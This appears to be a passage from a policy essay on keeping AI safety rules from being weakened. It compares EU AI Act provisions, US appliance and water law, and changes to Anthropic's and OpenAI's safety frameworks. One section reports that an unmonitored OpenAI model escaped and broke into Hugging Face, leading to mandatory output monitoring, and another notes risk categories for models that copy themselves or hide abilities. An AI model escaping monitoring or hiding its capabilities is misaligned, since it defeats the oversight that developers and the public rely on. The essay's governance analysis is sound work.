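Tightening also takes evidence, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. The main difference is that the Commission must delete an exemption when evidence shows it is letting harmful systems through, but may choose whether to add one when evidence shows the rules burden harmless systems.

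Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to these provisions, Articles 6(6) to 6(8) and 7(3). The European Union's amending regulation changes Article 6 only by adding three earlier paragraphs that narrow the meaning of "safety component". It also adds a condition of the same kind in Article 2(13). The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where AI in regulated products may be exempt from some of the Act's duties, but it may allow this only where product law gives equal or better protection and the Act's overall level of protection does not fall.

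The word "overall" leaves the Commission a lot of room. It could exempt some hiring tools, tighten the exemption for credit scoring, and argue that total protection had stayed the same, even though job applicants had less protection and borrowers had more. Article 7(3) is looser still because it counts protection under all EU law. The Commission could remove a use from the list and argue that data protection law is a substitute.

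Article 51(3), which covers the compute threshold for general-purpose models, has no such condition and does not forbid a change that lowers protection.

Nobody has tested these conditions in court, and the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Member states, the Parliament and the Council could ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act. A campaign group would find that much harder, because private parties normally have to show that an act concerns them directly. EU judges also tend to accept the Commission's technical assessments unless it has made an obvious error.

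### Forty years of appliance standards

American law on household appliance efficiency has a much longer record. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, as later amended, the Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency or maximum energy use for more than 60 product categories. Two provisions together push these standards toward being stricter.

The U.S. law on appliance efficiency standards contains two relevant clauses. The *review clause*, 42 U.S.C. 6295(m), requires the Department of Energy to propose a new standard or publish a finding that the old one needs no change within six years of issuing a standard. After such a finding, the department must review the standard again within three years. The anti-backsliding clause is in 6295(o), which Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) reproduces. It says the Secretary of Energy "may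 not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product or lowers its minimum efficiency. A review can therefore keep a standard or tighten it, but cannot loosen it.

The clause stops the department from loosening its rules but cannot make it tighten them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), the department reported 33 overdue rulemakings in 2021, about half its inventory, and 25 of them had missed the date for a periodic review.

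Anyone a standard will adversely affect can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The main test of the anti-backsliding clause concerned central air conditioners. Manufacturers rate these by SEER, the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. On January 22, 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office, the department published a standard of 13 that the Clinton administration had prepared. ENR's *Federal Court Overturns DOE Air Conditioner Standard* gives the earlier minimum, which Congress had set in 1987, as 9.7 or 10 depending on the type of unit. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses 23 percent less electricity than one rated 10, and one rated 12 uses 17 percent less.

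The new administration postponed the standard's effective date and in May 2002 lowered the standard from 13 to 12. The Natural Resources Defense Council, consumer groups and several states sued. The government argued that because the stricter standard had never taken effect, replacing it was not a rollback. The Second Circuit rejected that argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2004), the court ruled that once the department had published 13, it could not adopt a lower standard. Manufacturers had to meet 13 from January 2006.

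Starting protection at publication made the clause much stronger. If protection had begun only when manufacturers had to comply, each new administration would have had several years to undo its predecessor's standards. But a rule remains unprotected until it is published. Utility Dive reports that the department withdrew a rule for electric motors after an official had signed it and released it to the public, but before it appeared in the Federal Register. Manufacturers and utilities had supported the rule, which the department expected to save businesses up to $56 billion over 30 years of sales.

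### Attempts to get round the clause since 2025

In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions to cut back or remove appliance standards. Most of these actions depend on new readings of the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) describes three readings: that the clause protects only the levels Congress itself wrote into the statute, that it covers only products Congress named, and that it does not apply to some limits on water use.

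The argument about Congress's own levels would do the most damage, because it would let the department return many products to standards from decades ago. It is hard to reconcile with the air-conditioner case, where the court blocked a cut from 13 to 12 even though Congress's figure was about 10. Legal Planet adds that the clause applies to every covered product, including those the department itself added to the list. Congress set no figures for those, so on the department's reading the clause would not protect them. The department has a better case on water, because in *Louisiana v. Department of Energy* (2024) the Fifth Circuit doubted that it may regulate the water use of dishwashers and washing machines at all.

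No court has ruled on the new readings, because the department has not completed most of the actions. Only two of the 24 had become final rules by August 2026. One removed a group of gas products from the programme, and the other repealed the definition of a showerhead. The repeal leaves the legal flow limit per showerhead in place but may allow a fixture with several nozzles to count as several showerheads. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering the cutbacks.

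Other routes avoided the clause altogether, and several worked.

| Route | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling new standards by resolution | Congress and the president | Three standards cancelled in 2025, for gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators |
| Changing sides in a lawsuit | The federal government | In June 2026 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a ruling that had upheld standards for furnaces and water heaters |
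| Attacking how the department adopted a standard | Seven states | In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the standards for stoves and ovens |
| Not enforcing | The Department of Energy | Little visible enforcement for 14 months, until a lawsuit against a manufacturer in March 2026 |

Gas associations brought the furnace case, arguing that the standards would in effect remove a whole type of appliance from the market. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (2026), the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court in April 2026 that they now agreed the department had misread the law. If a court strikes down a standard for that reason, the department has not "prescribed" anything, so the clause does not apply.

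A US appeals court voided the stove standards because the Biden administration had used a procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, which skips the usual public comment, although it knew that many states objected (KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*). An agency that hurries a strict standard through before an election may therefore lose the protection against later loosening that it was hurrying to secure.

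An anti-backsliding clause of this kind binds the agency but not the legislature, so Congress had the easiest route to loosening the standards. It cancelled three within months, while the department was still working on its own proposals a year and a half after announcing them. Congress used fast-track resolutions, which also bar the department from issuing substantially similar standards unless a new statute allows it. To cancel older standards, Congress would need to pass an ordinary statute. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, H.R. 4626, that would let the Secretary revoke standards and would end the six-year reviews, and the bill then went to a Senate committee. In Europe too, the Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties without having to meet the conditions that Articles 6 and 7 impose on the Commission.

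Even so, the clause has made the standards harder to lower. The department could otherwise have lowered each one by an ordinary regulation, leaving opponents to argue in court about costs and savings. It now has to defend a strained reading of the statute, and after *Loper Bright* it cannot count on judges to defer. Those who want looser standards have to persuade Congress instead, where members vote in public.

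### Clauses with exceptions

The appliance clause allows no exceptions for mistakes. The Clean Water Act does. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which lasts up to five years. Section 402(o) generally prevents regulators from giving the factory a looser limit when they renew the permit, but lists circumstances in which they may:

- the factory has changed materially and substantially;
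- new information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the outset;
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law in setting certain limits;
- events outside the factory's control make a looser limit necessary, and it has no reasonable remedy;
- the factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still cannot meet the limit.

In the last case, the regulator can loosen the limit only to the level the factory actually achieves. Under every exception, the new limit must be at least as strict as the national guidelines in force and must not cause the river to breach its water quality standard.

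AI rules should not copy the exception for new information word for word, because it does not count revised regulations, guidance or test methods as new information. That exclusion makes sense for water, since an agency could otherwise justify loosening a rule by publishing a new test. But much of the new evidence about AI models comes from better tests, so an AI clause could accept a new test as evidence if someone other than the agency and the developer has shown that it works.

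Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a limit on national emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. Under sections 21 and 22, ministers can alter a budget, but only if significant changes have affected the basis on which they set it. They must first get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, publish their reasons if they depart from that advice, and win a vote in Parliament.

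These conditions were tested soon after the Act passed. In 2011 the government adopted a budget for 2023 to 2027 but, after objections within the cabinet about its cost to industry, promised to review it in 2014. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify loosening the budget, and ministers kept it. They might have kept it anyway, but the Act made it difficult to present an old disagreement about cost as new evidence.

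The British conditions also apply to making a budget stricter, so they guard against changes made without evidence but do not make loosening harder than tightening. Ministers can also carry an unused part of one budget into the next, though only after consulting the committee. This loosens the later budget without formally altering it.

### How sure to be before loosening

Making a rule harder to loosen than to tighten makes sense if a rule that is too loose costs more than one that is too strict. Suppose wrongly loosening a duty would cause $90 million of harm a year, while wrongly keeping it would waste $10 million. If the agency is 80 percent sure the duty is unneeded, loosening it has an expected cost of $18 million a year (20 percent of $90 million), while keeping it has an expected cost of $8 million (80 percent of $10 million). The agency should therefore keep the duty, even though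 it is probably unneeded.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the duty is unneeded, *L* the cost of wrongly loosening it and *K* the cost of wrongly keeping it. Loosening is better when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *pK*, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *K*)

| Wrongly loosening costs | Loosen only if the chance that the duty is unneeded exceeds |
|---|---|
| As much as wrongly keeping | 50% |
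| Twice as much | 67% |
| Four times as much | 80% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |

A duty to guard against the theft of a dangerous model might belong near the bottom of the table, while a duty to file a form in a particular format might belong near the top. A single clause that set one standard of proof for a whole statute would be wrong for many of its duties.

How long each mistake lasts also matters. If officials would notice a wrongly loosened duty and restore it within two years, the harm in the example comes to $180 million. If the clause keeps an unneeded duty in place for ten years, the waste comes to $100 million. The ratio of harm to waste then falls from 9 to 1.8, and the required confidence from 90 to 64 percent. This argument fails if the harm could be a single irreversible disaster, because restoring the duty afterwards would not help.

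None of this justifies a complete ban on loosening, since some level of confidence that a duty is unneeded is always enough to justify removing it. The case for a ban rests on distrust of whoever assesses the evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 duties are unneeded. An agency under industry pressure correctly identifies 18 of the 20, but also declares 8 of the 80 necessary duties unneeded, so 18 of its 26 findings (69 percent) are correct. If an outside body had to confirm each finding, it would confirm 12 of the correct ones and 1 of the mistaken ones. Assuming that keeping one unneeded duty costs 1 unit a year, a complete ban, the agency alone, and the agency with outside confirmation compare as follows.

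| Arrangement | Yearly cost if wrongly loosening costs 9 | Yearly cost if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may loosen | 20 | 20 |
| The agency decides alone | 74 | 18 |
| The agency needs outside confirmation | 17 | 10 |

When the stakes are lopsided, a ban does far better than trusting this agency. When they are more even, the agency does slightly better than the ban, despite the pressure on it. Outside confirmation does best in both columns, but when the stakes are lopsided, its lead over the ban is so small that one more mistaken confirmation would reverse it. These numbers are invented, and a legislature would have to guess at its own, but it can still ask how often the agency has been wrong before, and in which direction.

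### Mistakes that become permanent

One objection to the clause is that it preserves the mistakes of legislators and agencies. The air-conditioner industry made this argument in 2004. According to Supply House Times' *Air Conditioner Standard Set at 13 SEER*, the industry's trade association believed that in many states the energy savings from a SEER of 13 would not cover the higher price. People would then keep old, wasteful units, and some poor or elderly people might go without cooling. The Second Circuit did not decide whether that was true, because the economics did not matter once it had found that the clause applied.

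The department's forecasts can also be well off. In 2016 it estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, but in 2021 it cut that estimate by a third, to 0.25. A correction of that size could mean that a standard that had seemed worthwhile is wasteful. The Congressional Research Service therefore lists a power to revoke a standard when updated figures no longer support it among Congress's options.

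Legal Planet defends the appliance clause on two grounds. It argues that the clause gives manufacturers more reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, because they can no longer lobby the department for a lower standard. It also notes that efficiency standards have become easier to meet as technology has improved. An appliance standard mistakenly set too high therefore becomes less expensive to live with, but the same may not be true of AI rules. Screening a model for a dangerous ability could become cheaper as tools improve, or more expensive as models become harder to test.

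For AI, a better answer is to allow exceptions for error and new information, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the looser rule. A company that says a duty is useless would have to show that it is, and the agency would have to publish the evidence and let outsiders challenge it. This puts small companies at a disadvantage, since they may suffer most from a bad duty but can least afford to gather the evidence against it. The agency could help by collecting evidence itself during scheduled reviews.

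The clause may also make regulators reluctant to adopt strict rules at all. Suppose a new testing duty would bring a net gain of $10 million a year if it works and a net loss of the same amount if it doesn't, and the regulator gives it a 40 percent chance of working. If the regulator can drop a failed duty after two years, the expected result over ten years is a gain of $28 million. If it has to keep a failed duty for all ten years, the expected result is a loss of $20 million, and a sensible regulator won't try it.

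It is hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody keeps a record of rules that regulators decided not to propose. The clause did not stop the Department of Energy from continuing to adopt stricter standards after 2004. But the department's standards must pass an economic test before adoption, and AI regulators will often have to act on much less evidence. A legislature could exempt new duties from the clause for their first two or three years. Companies would then concentrate their lobbying on that period, though the campaign for the duty would still be fresh.

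A ban on loosening also gives an outgoing administration a reason to publish strict standards in its last weeks, as happened with air conditioners. Every later administration must then keep those standards until the legislature intervenes, even if the next one would have rejected them on their merits.

### Stricter on what scale?

A clause against loosening works only if people can tell which of two rules is looser. With appliances they usually can, because the U.S. Code (2023) defines efficiency as a product's useful output divided by its energy use, measured by an official test procedure. A minimum of 12 is therefore looser than a minimum of 13. If a new test procedure would alter a product's measured efficiency, the department has to adjust the standard to match, so that the new test does not accidentally loosen or tighten the rule.

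Some duties in AI law also fit on a single scale. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 15-day one, and an audit every year is stricter than one every three years. A legislature can protect such duties with a simple clause. Coverage is harder to protect. Suppose a compute threshold covers 40 models, and an agency wants to replace it with a test of dangerous abilities that would cover 28 of those models and 10 smaller ones. The new rule would be looser by a simple count, covering 38 models instead of 40. But if the 12 models it drops are harmless and the 10 it adds can break into computer networks, it would protect people better. A clause that forbids exempting any model already covered would block this improvement.

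Evaluations are even harder to rank. An agency might replace 500 multiple-choice questions about biology with 30 long laboratory-planning tasks marked by experts. The new test has fewer items, a different pass mark and a different subject, so the two can't be compared in a common unit. Keeping the old test is no safer, because questions leak into training data and developers learn how to score well on it. After a few years, a model's score may be a poor measure of the danger, even though the rule hasn't changed. A clause meant to stop the rule from being weakened could therefore weaken it by freezing the test.

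The AI Act's formula, "overall level of protection", avoids this trap by letting the Commission compare whole packages. But it makes almost any change arguable, and the Commission makes the comparison itself. A drafter can leave less room for argument by fixing the method of comparison in the statute. For example, the old and new tests could run side by side for a year, and a developer would face the stricter duties if its model triggered either one. The agency could then retire the old test only if an independent body found that the new one had caught at least as many of the models that later proved dangerous.

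That comparison would rest on few cases. If the old test caught 9 of 12 dangerous models and the new one caught 11, the difference could easily be luck. The new test might also have caught three models that could attack computer networks and that the old one missed, but missed one the old test caught, such as a model that could help make a pathogen. Deciding whether to accept that exchange means judging which harms matter more, and the legislature should decide in advance whether the agency may make that judgement. If it may not, the agency would have to keep the old biology questions alongside the new test, and developers would have to pay for both.

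## Controlling how companies change their own safety frameworks

An anti-backsliding clause can stop an agency from weakening its rules, but the American frontier laws let developers decide most of what their safety rules contain. SB 53 sets no level of security and lists no tests that a model must pass, so a large developer's duties depend mostly on its own framework. If that framework requires two outside test teams before a release, the developer can reduce its legal duty by changing the framework to require only one, without a vote or public consultation.

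### What the laws require when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a framework must explain how the developer will revisit it and what would prompt an update. The developer must review it at least once a year. After a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A developer could therefore lower a standard, release a model under it and explain the change up to 30 days later, though the attorney general might argue that the old version still applied until the new one was published. The statute doesn't define a material change or require a marked-up comparison with the old text. It also sets no test for the justification, so it would be enough for a developer to say that its competitors do less.

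A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, as ZwillGen explains. This helps against a company that secretly breaks its framework, but it doesn't stop a company from openly weakening the framework first. New York has the same 30-day rule for material changes. Illinois also requires a framework and adds a yearly outside audit.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works, for example after a near miss. They must record how and why they made each change, and give the unredacted text to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days. The public may see only a summary.

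The code also requires a framework to be at least "state of the art", so the AI Office has a basis for objecting to weaker safeguards that California's attorney general lacks. But the office doesn't approve changes in advance, and the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do. If all the others have dropped a safeguard, the last company to drop it can say it still meets the standard.

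The code can change too. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, especially as technical standards appear. Developers and national authorities can take part, with support from academics and civil society. The Act doesn't require a vote on changes or prohibit a weaker code.

None of these rules expressly forbids a company to lower its framework because a safeguard was expensive or because a rival had abandoned it.

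They also may not cover the document that most people read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in a footnote that the company handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI likewise describes its general approach in its Preparedness Framework and addresses specific regulatory obligations in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own section on updates and approval. The companies have a sensible reason to separate these documents, since the legal definition of a catastrophe differs from the dangers they worry about most. But a company can then weaken its best-known policy without necessarily triggering the 30-day rule. California's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk partly fills this gap, because it isn't limited to one document.

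### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge.

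| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses until they are | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations |
| What counts as enough | Required safeguards for each level of capability | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Future safety work | Safeguards due when models reach a threshold | A public roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
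| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months |

Both situations involve models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will hold back such a model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while the lead lasts. If every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the commercial pressure to skip a safeguard is likely to be greatest.

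Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also considered fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for abilities that nobody understood yet.

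Some evidence supported the complaint about rigidity. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A pledge tied to a level that nobody can measure may not work. But the admission also suggests that Anthropic gave up the pledge just as it might have begun to matter.

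Critics objected most to the break with an earlier promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the pledge had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have said so in writing. This criticism is partly unfair, because the October 2024 version already had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But that footnote was an exception to a general duty to pause, which under version 3.0 applies only in special cases.

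The change weakened the policy by the definition used here. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was relying on a forecast, which may well be right. It could have made a narrower change by keeping the general duty, expanding the exception and publishing a finding each time it used the exception. The new policy may still have advantages, since a modest promise that a company keeps can be more useful than an ambitious one that it drops under pressure, and outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old reports.

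Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the fully unredacted reports. Since then, the policy has required only that a group of at least 200 employees receive them. Anthropic said the change was needed to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

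The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to last year's pace, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend would not have accelerated. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply, so changing its definition affects those safeguards too.

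In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but it can also end such a pause whenever it likes. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since its stock market debut that month.

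### OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the capability levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The second version, released in April 2025, was stricter than the first in some ways and looser in others. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. It also reports that OpenAI stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had reached "medium" risk in that area. OpenAI would not release any model above medium risk under the first version, but under the second it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, according to Fortune (2025).

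On 18 August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It said the incident was not the only reason, as its models were also approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023 (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The most concrete change was to make close monitoring of a model's output mandatory in its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

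OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. It was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, describes stricter practices: frontier training without live internet access, monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

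These practices go well beyond what OpenAI did before July, so the rewrite looks like an update so far. But a blog post about current practice is easier to abandon than a framework the company must follow by law. When the new text appears, readers can check whether the monitoring has become a commitment, where the thresholds are set, and whether OpenAI can still relax its safeguards when a rival does.

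A company can also weaken a framework without changing its text. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to the document, but not a decision to move the people who carry it out.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

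Alongside its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reproduces the four conditions OpenAI set. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

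The argument for such a clause is that a careful company does little to protect the public by withholding a model if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. The company would lose customers and influence, and anyone planning an attack would use the other model.

But several companies may reason this way at once. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding an independent 1 percent chance. Each of the four can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the annual risk to about 13.5 percent. OpenAI's last condition doesn't prevent this, because a company can stay slightly safer than the least careful developer while giving up most of its own safeguards.

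The companies also judge their rivals for themselves, often without seeing how those rivals protect their models. A drafter could allow such a reduction only after a regulator had confirmed the facts about the rival, and only for a limited time. The developer should also have to estimate the risk if every company used the same exception.

Rivals can raise standards too. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and argues that companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers, but he still wants legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have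 also called for common standards so that careful developers do not lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If the law held every developer to the same minimum, companies would have much less reason to seek exceptions based on what their rivals do.

### Four remedies compared

Legislators can rely on disclosure, require a regulator's approval before a company weakens its framework, write minimum content into the law, or use outside auditors. Anthropic's February 2026 change is a useful test of these options if we treat its policy as though it had been its legal framework.

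| Remedy | What a company must do before lowering a standard | Probable effect on Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in California | Nothing, since the explanation can follow the change | None, because Anthropic published its reasons anyway |
| A regulator's approval | Persuade the regulator that protection remains adequate | Anthropic would have had to defend its forecast about rivals |
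| Minimum content in law | Stay above the minimum | None, unless the minimum included a duty to pause |
| Outside audit of compliance | Nothing | None, because the auditor would have checked the new text |

Disclosure imposes little burden and lets a company fix a faulty safeguard quickly, but it works only if somebody can impose consequences on the company for a bad change. Anthropic's critics had the text, the reasons and a log of changes, yet Anthropic still dropped the pledge. Legislators could improve disclosure by requiring companies to give notice and publish a marked-up comparison before a change that weakens a safeguard takes effect. Anthropic already publishes new versions of its policy on or before the day they apply, so it is practical to require earlier notice than California does.

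Requiring companies to get approval for changes to their safety plans has a precedent in American nuclear regulation. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), a nuclear plant's operator may change its emergency plan without permission if its analysis shows that the plan would remain as effective, but it must report the change within 30 days. The operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making a change that reduces the plan's effectiveness.

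If AI legislators copied this approval rule, companies might promise less. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year and has a one-in-four chance of proving useless. The expected waste is $5 million if the developer can drop the safeguard after a year, but $20 million if getting approval to drop it takes another three years. Because the law doesn't require the developer to promise that safeguard, the developer may leave it out, or promise "appropriate safeguards" and later reinterpret the phrase without amending its framework. Anthropic moved from required safeguards to flexible goals even without an approval rule. An understaffed regulator might also approve every change it received, and the company could then cite the approval as proof that its new standard was safe.

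A nuclear operator can't escape this way, because federal rules specify what an emergency plan must cover and the plant can't run without one. Approval therefore works better when rules also set minimum content. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set such minimums for frameworks. These could include a stated level of danger at which the developer will not release a model. The main objection is that officials know less than developers about which safeguards work. A poor minimum would force every company to spend money on the same mistake, and companies might treat even a good one as all they need to do.

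An audit that only checks compliance won't detect a weakened framework. If a developer cuts its safeguards from ten to seven and applies all seven, it will pass. Legislators could also ask the auditor to compare the old and new versions and publish an opinion on whether protection has fallen. That opinion would take more judgement than a compliance check, and the developer would usually be paying for it. Anthropic also notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for comprehensive outside review of its risk reports.

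The most workable arrangement is probably to require approval only for reductions in safeguards mandated by law, and advance notice for reductions in any further safeguards a company has promised. Companies could then try stricter promises without fear of being locked into them. The company could first classify each change as a reduction or a tightening, and the regulator could overrule it within a month. Any change the company calls a tightening should still take effect at once, because a company that finds a security flaw can't wait a month to fix it.

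## Protecting a rule from being overridden by a higher level of government

If California required developers to get a regulator's approval before dropping a safeguard, Congress could void that requirement with one sentence in a federal statute. State law cannot prevent this, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. But only some federal actions displace state law, and the wording of the federal and state laws affects how much of a state rule survives.

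### How federal law displaces state law

Courts recognise three forms of preemption. In *express preemption*, Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. *Conflict preemption* applies without such a statement when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In *field preemption*, Congress has regulated a subject so completely that it has left no room for the states. The Supreme Court found that Congress had done this for the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

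Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, so a claim of field preemption would be weak, and there are few federal duties for a state law to conflict with. Even if Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, they could obey California's 15-day deadline by reporting to both governments within 72 hours. It is harder to predict when a court would find that a state law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. A federal rule that deliberately left AI developers a choice of safety tests might displace a state rule requiring a particular test.

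Congress can also set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which displaces stricter ones. The Clean Air Act does both, letting states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories but not for new cars. Only California can ask for a waiver from the car rule, and other states may then copy its standards. In June 2025 Congress and the president cancelled three of those waivers by fast-track resolution, so even an exception written into a ceiling depends on later federal decisions.

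### A moratorium entrenches the absence of rules

A state legislature can normally tighten its own law by a simple majority. Under a federal ceiling, the same change needs approval from both chambers of Congress and the president, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so the ceiling is a form of entrenchment.

A moratorium puts a ceiling on state rules without creating a federal rule. It works like an anti-backsliding clause in reverse, since states could repeal protections but could not add any, whatever the evidence showed. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 training operations when a ten-year moratorium begins, and the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. By the end, the same ability would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long, but a moratorium would prevent states from adding protections even if it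 did.

A floor can lock in mistakes too. If Congress required a useless audit, no state could excuse its companies from it.

### The federal attempts since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents.

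The moratorium would have voided state laws directly. The measures that followed came from the executive branch, and none of them has that power.

| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force under Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Ask courts to void state laws | Void a law itself |
| Funding condition in the same order | Withhold some broadband money, if courts allow it | Stop a state that is willing to lose the money |
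| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Bind anyone |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement, July 2026 | Announce how the agency reads existing law | Bind a court |

The order, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force still needs a legal basis for each case, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute or an undue burden on interstate commerce. The second argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farms in other states bore most of the cost.

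The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme once they have paid for their networks. The Constitution gives Congress control of spending, and courts have stopped presidents from adding funding conditions that Congress never authorised. The condition is therefore open to challenge, but a state that needs the money may comply before a court decides.

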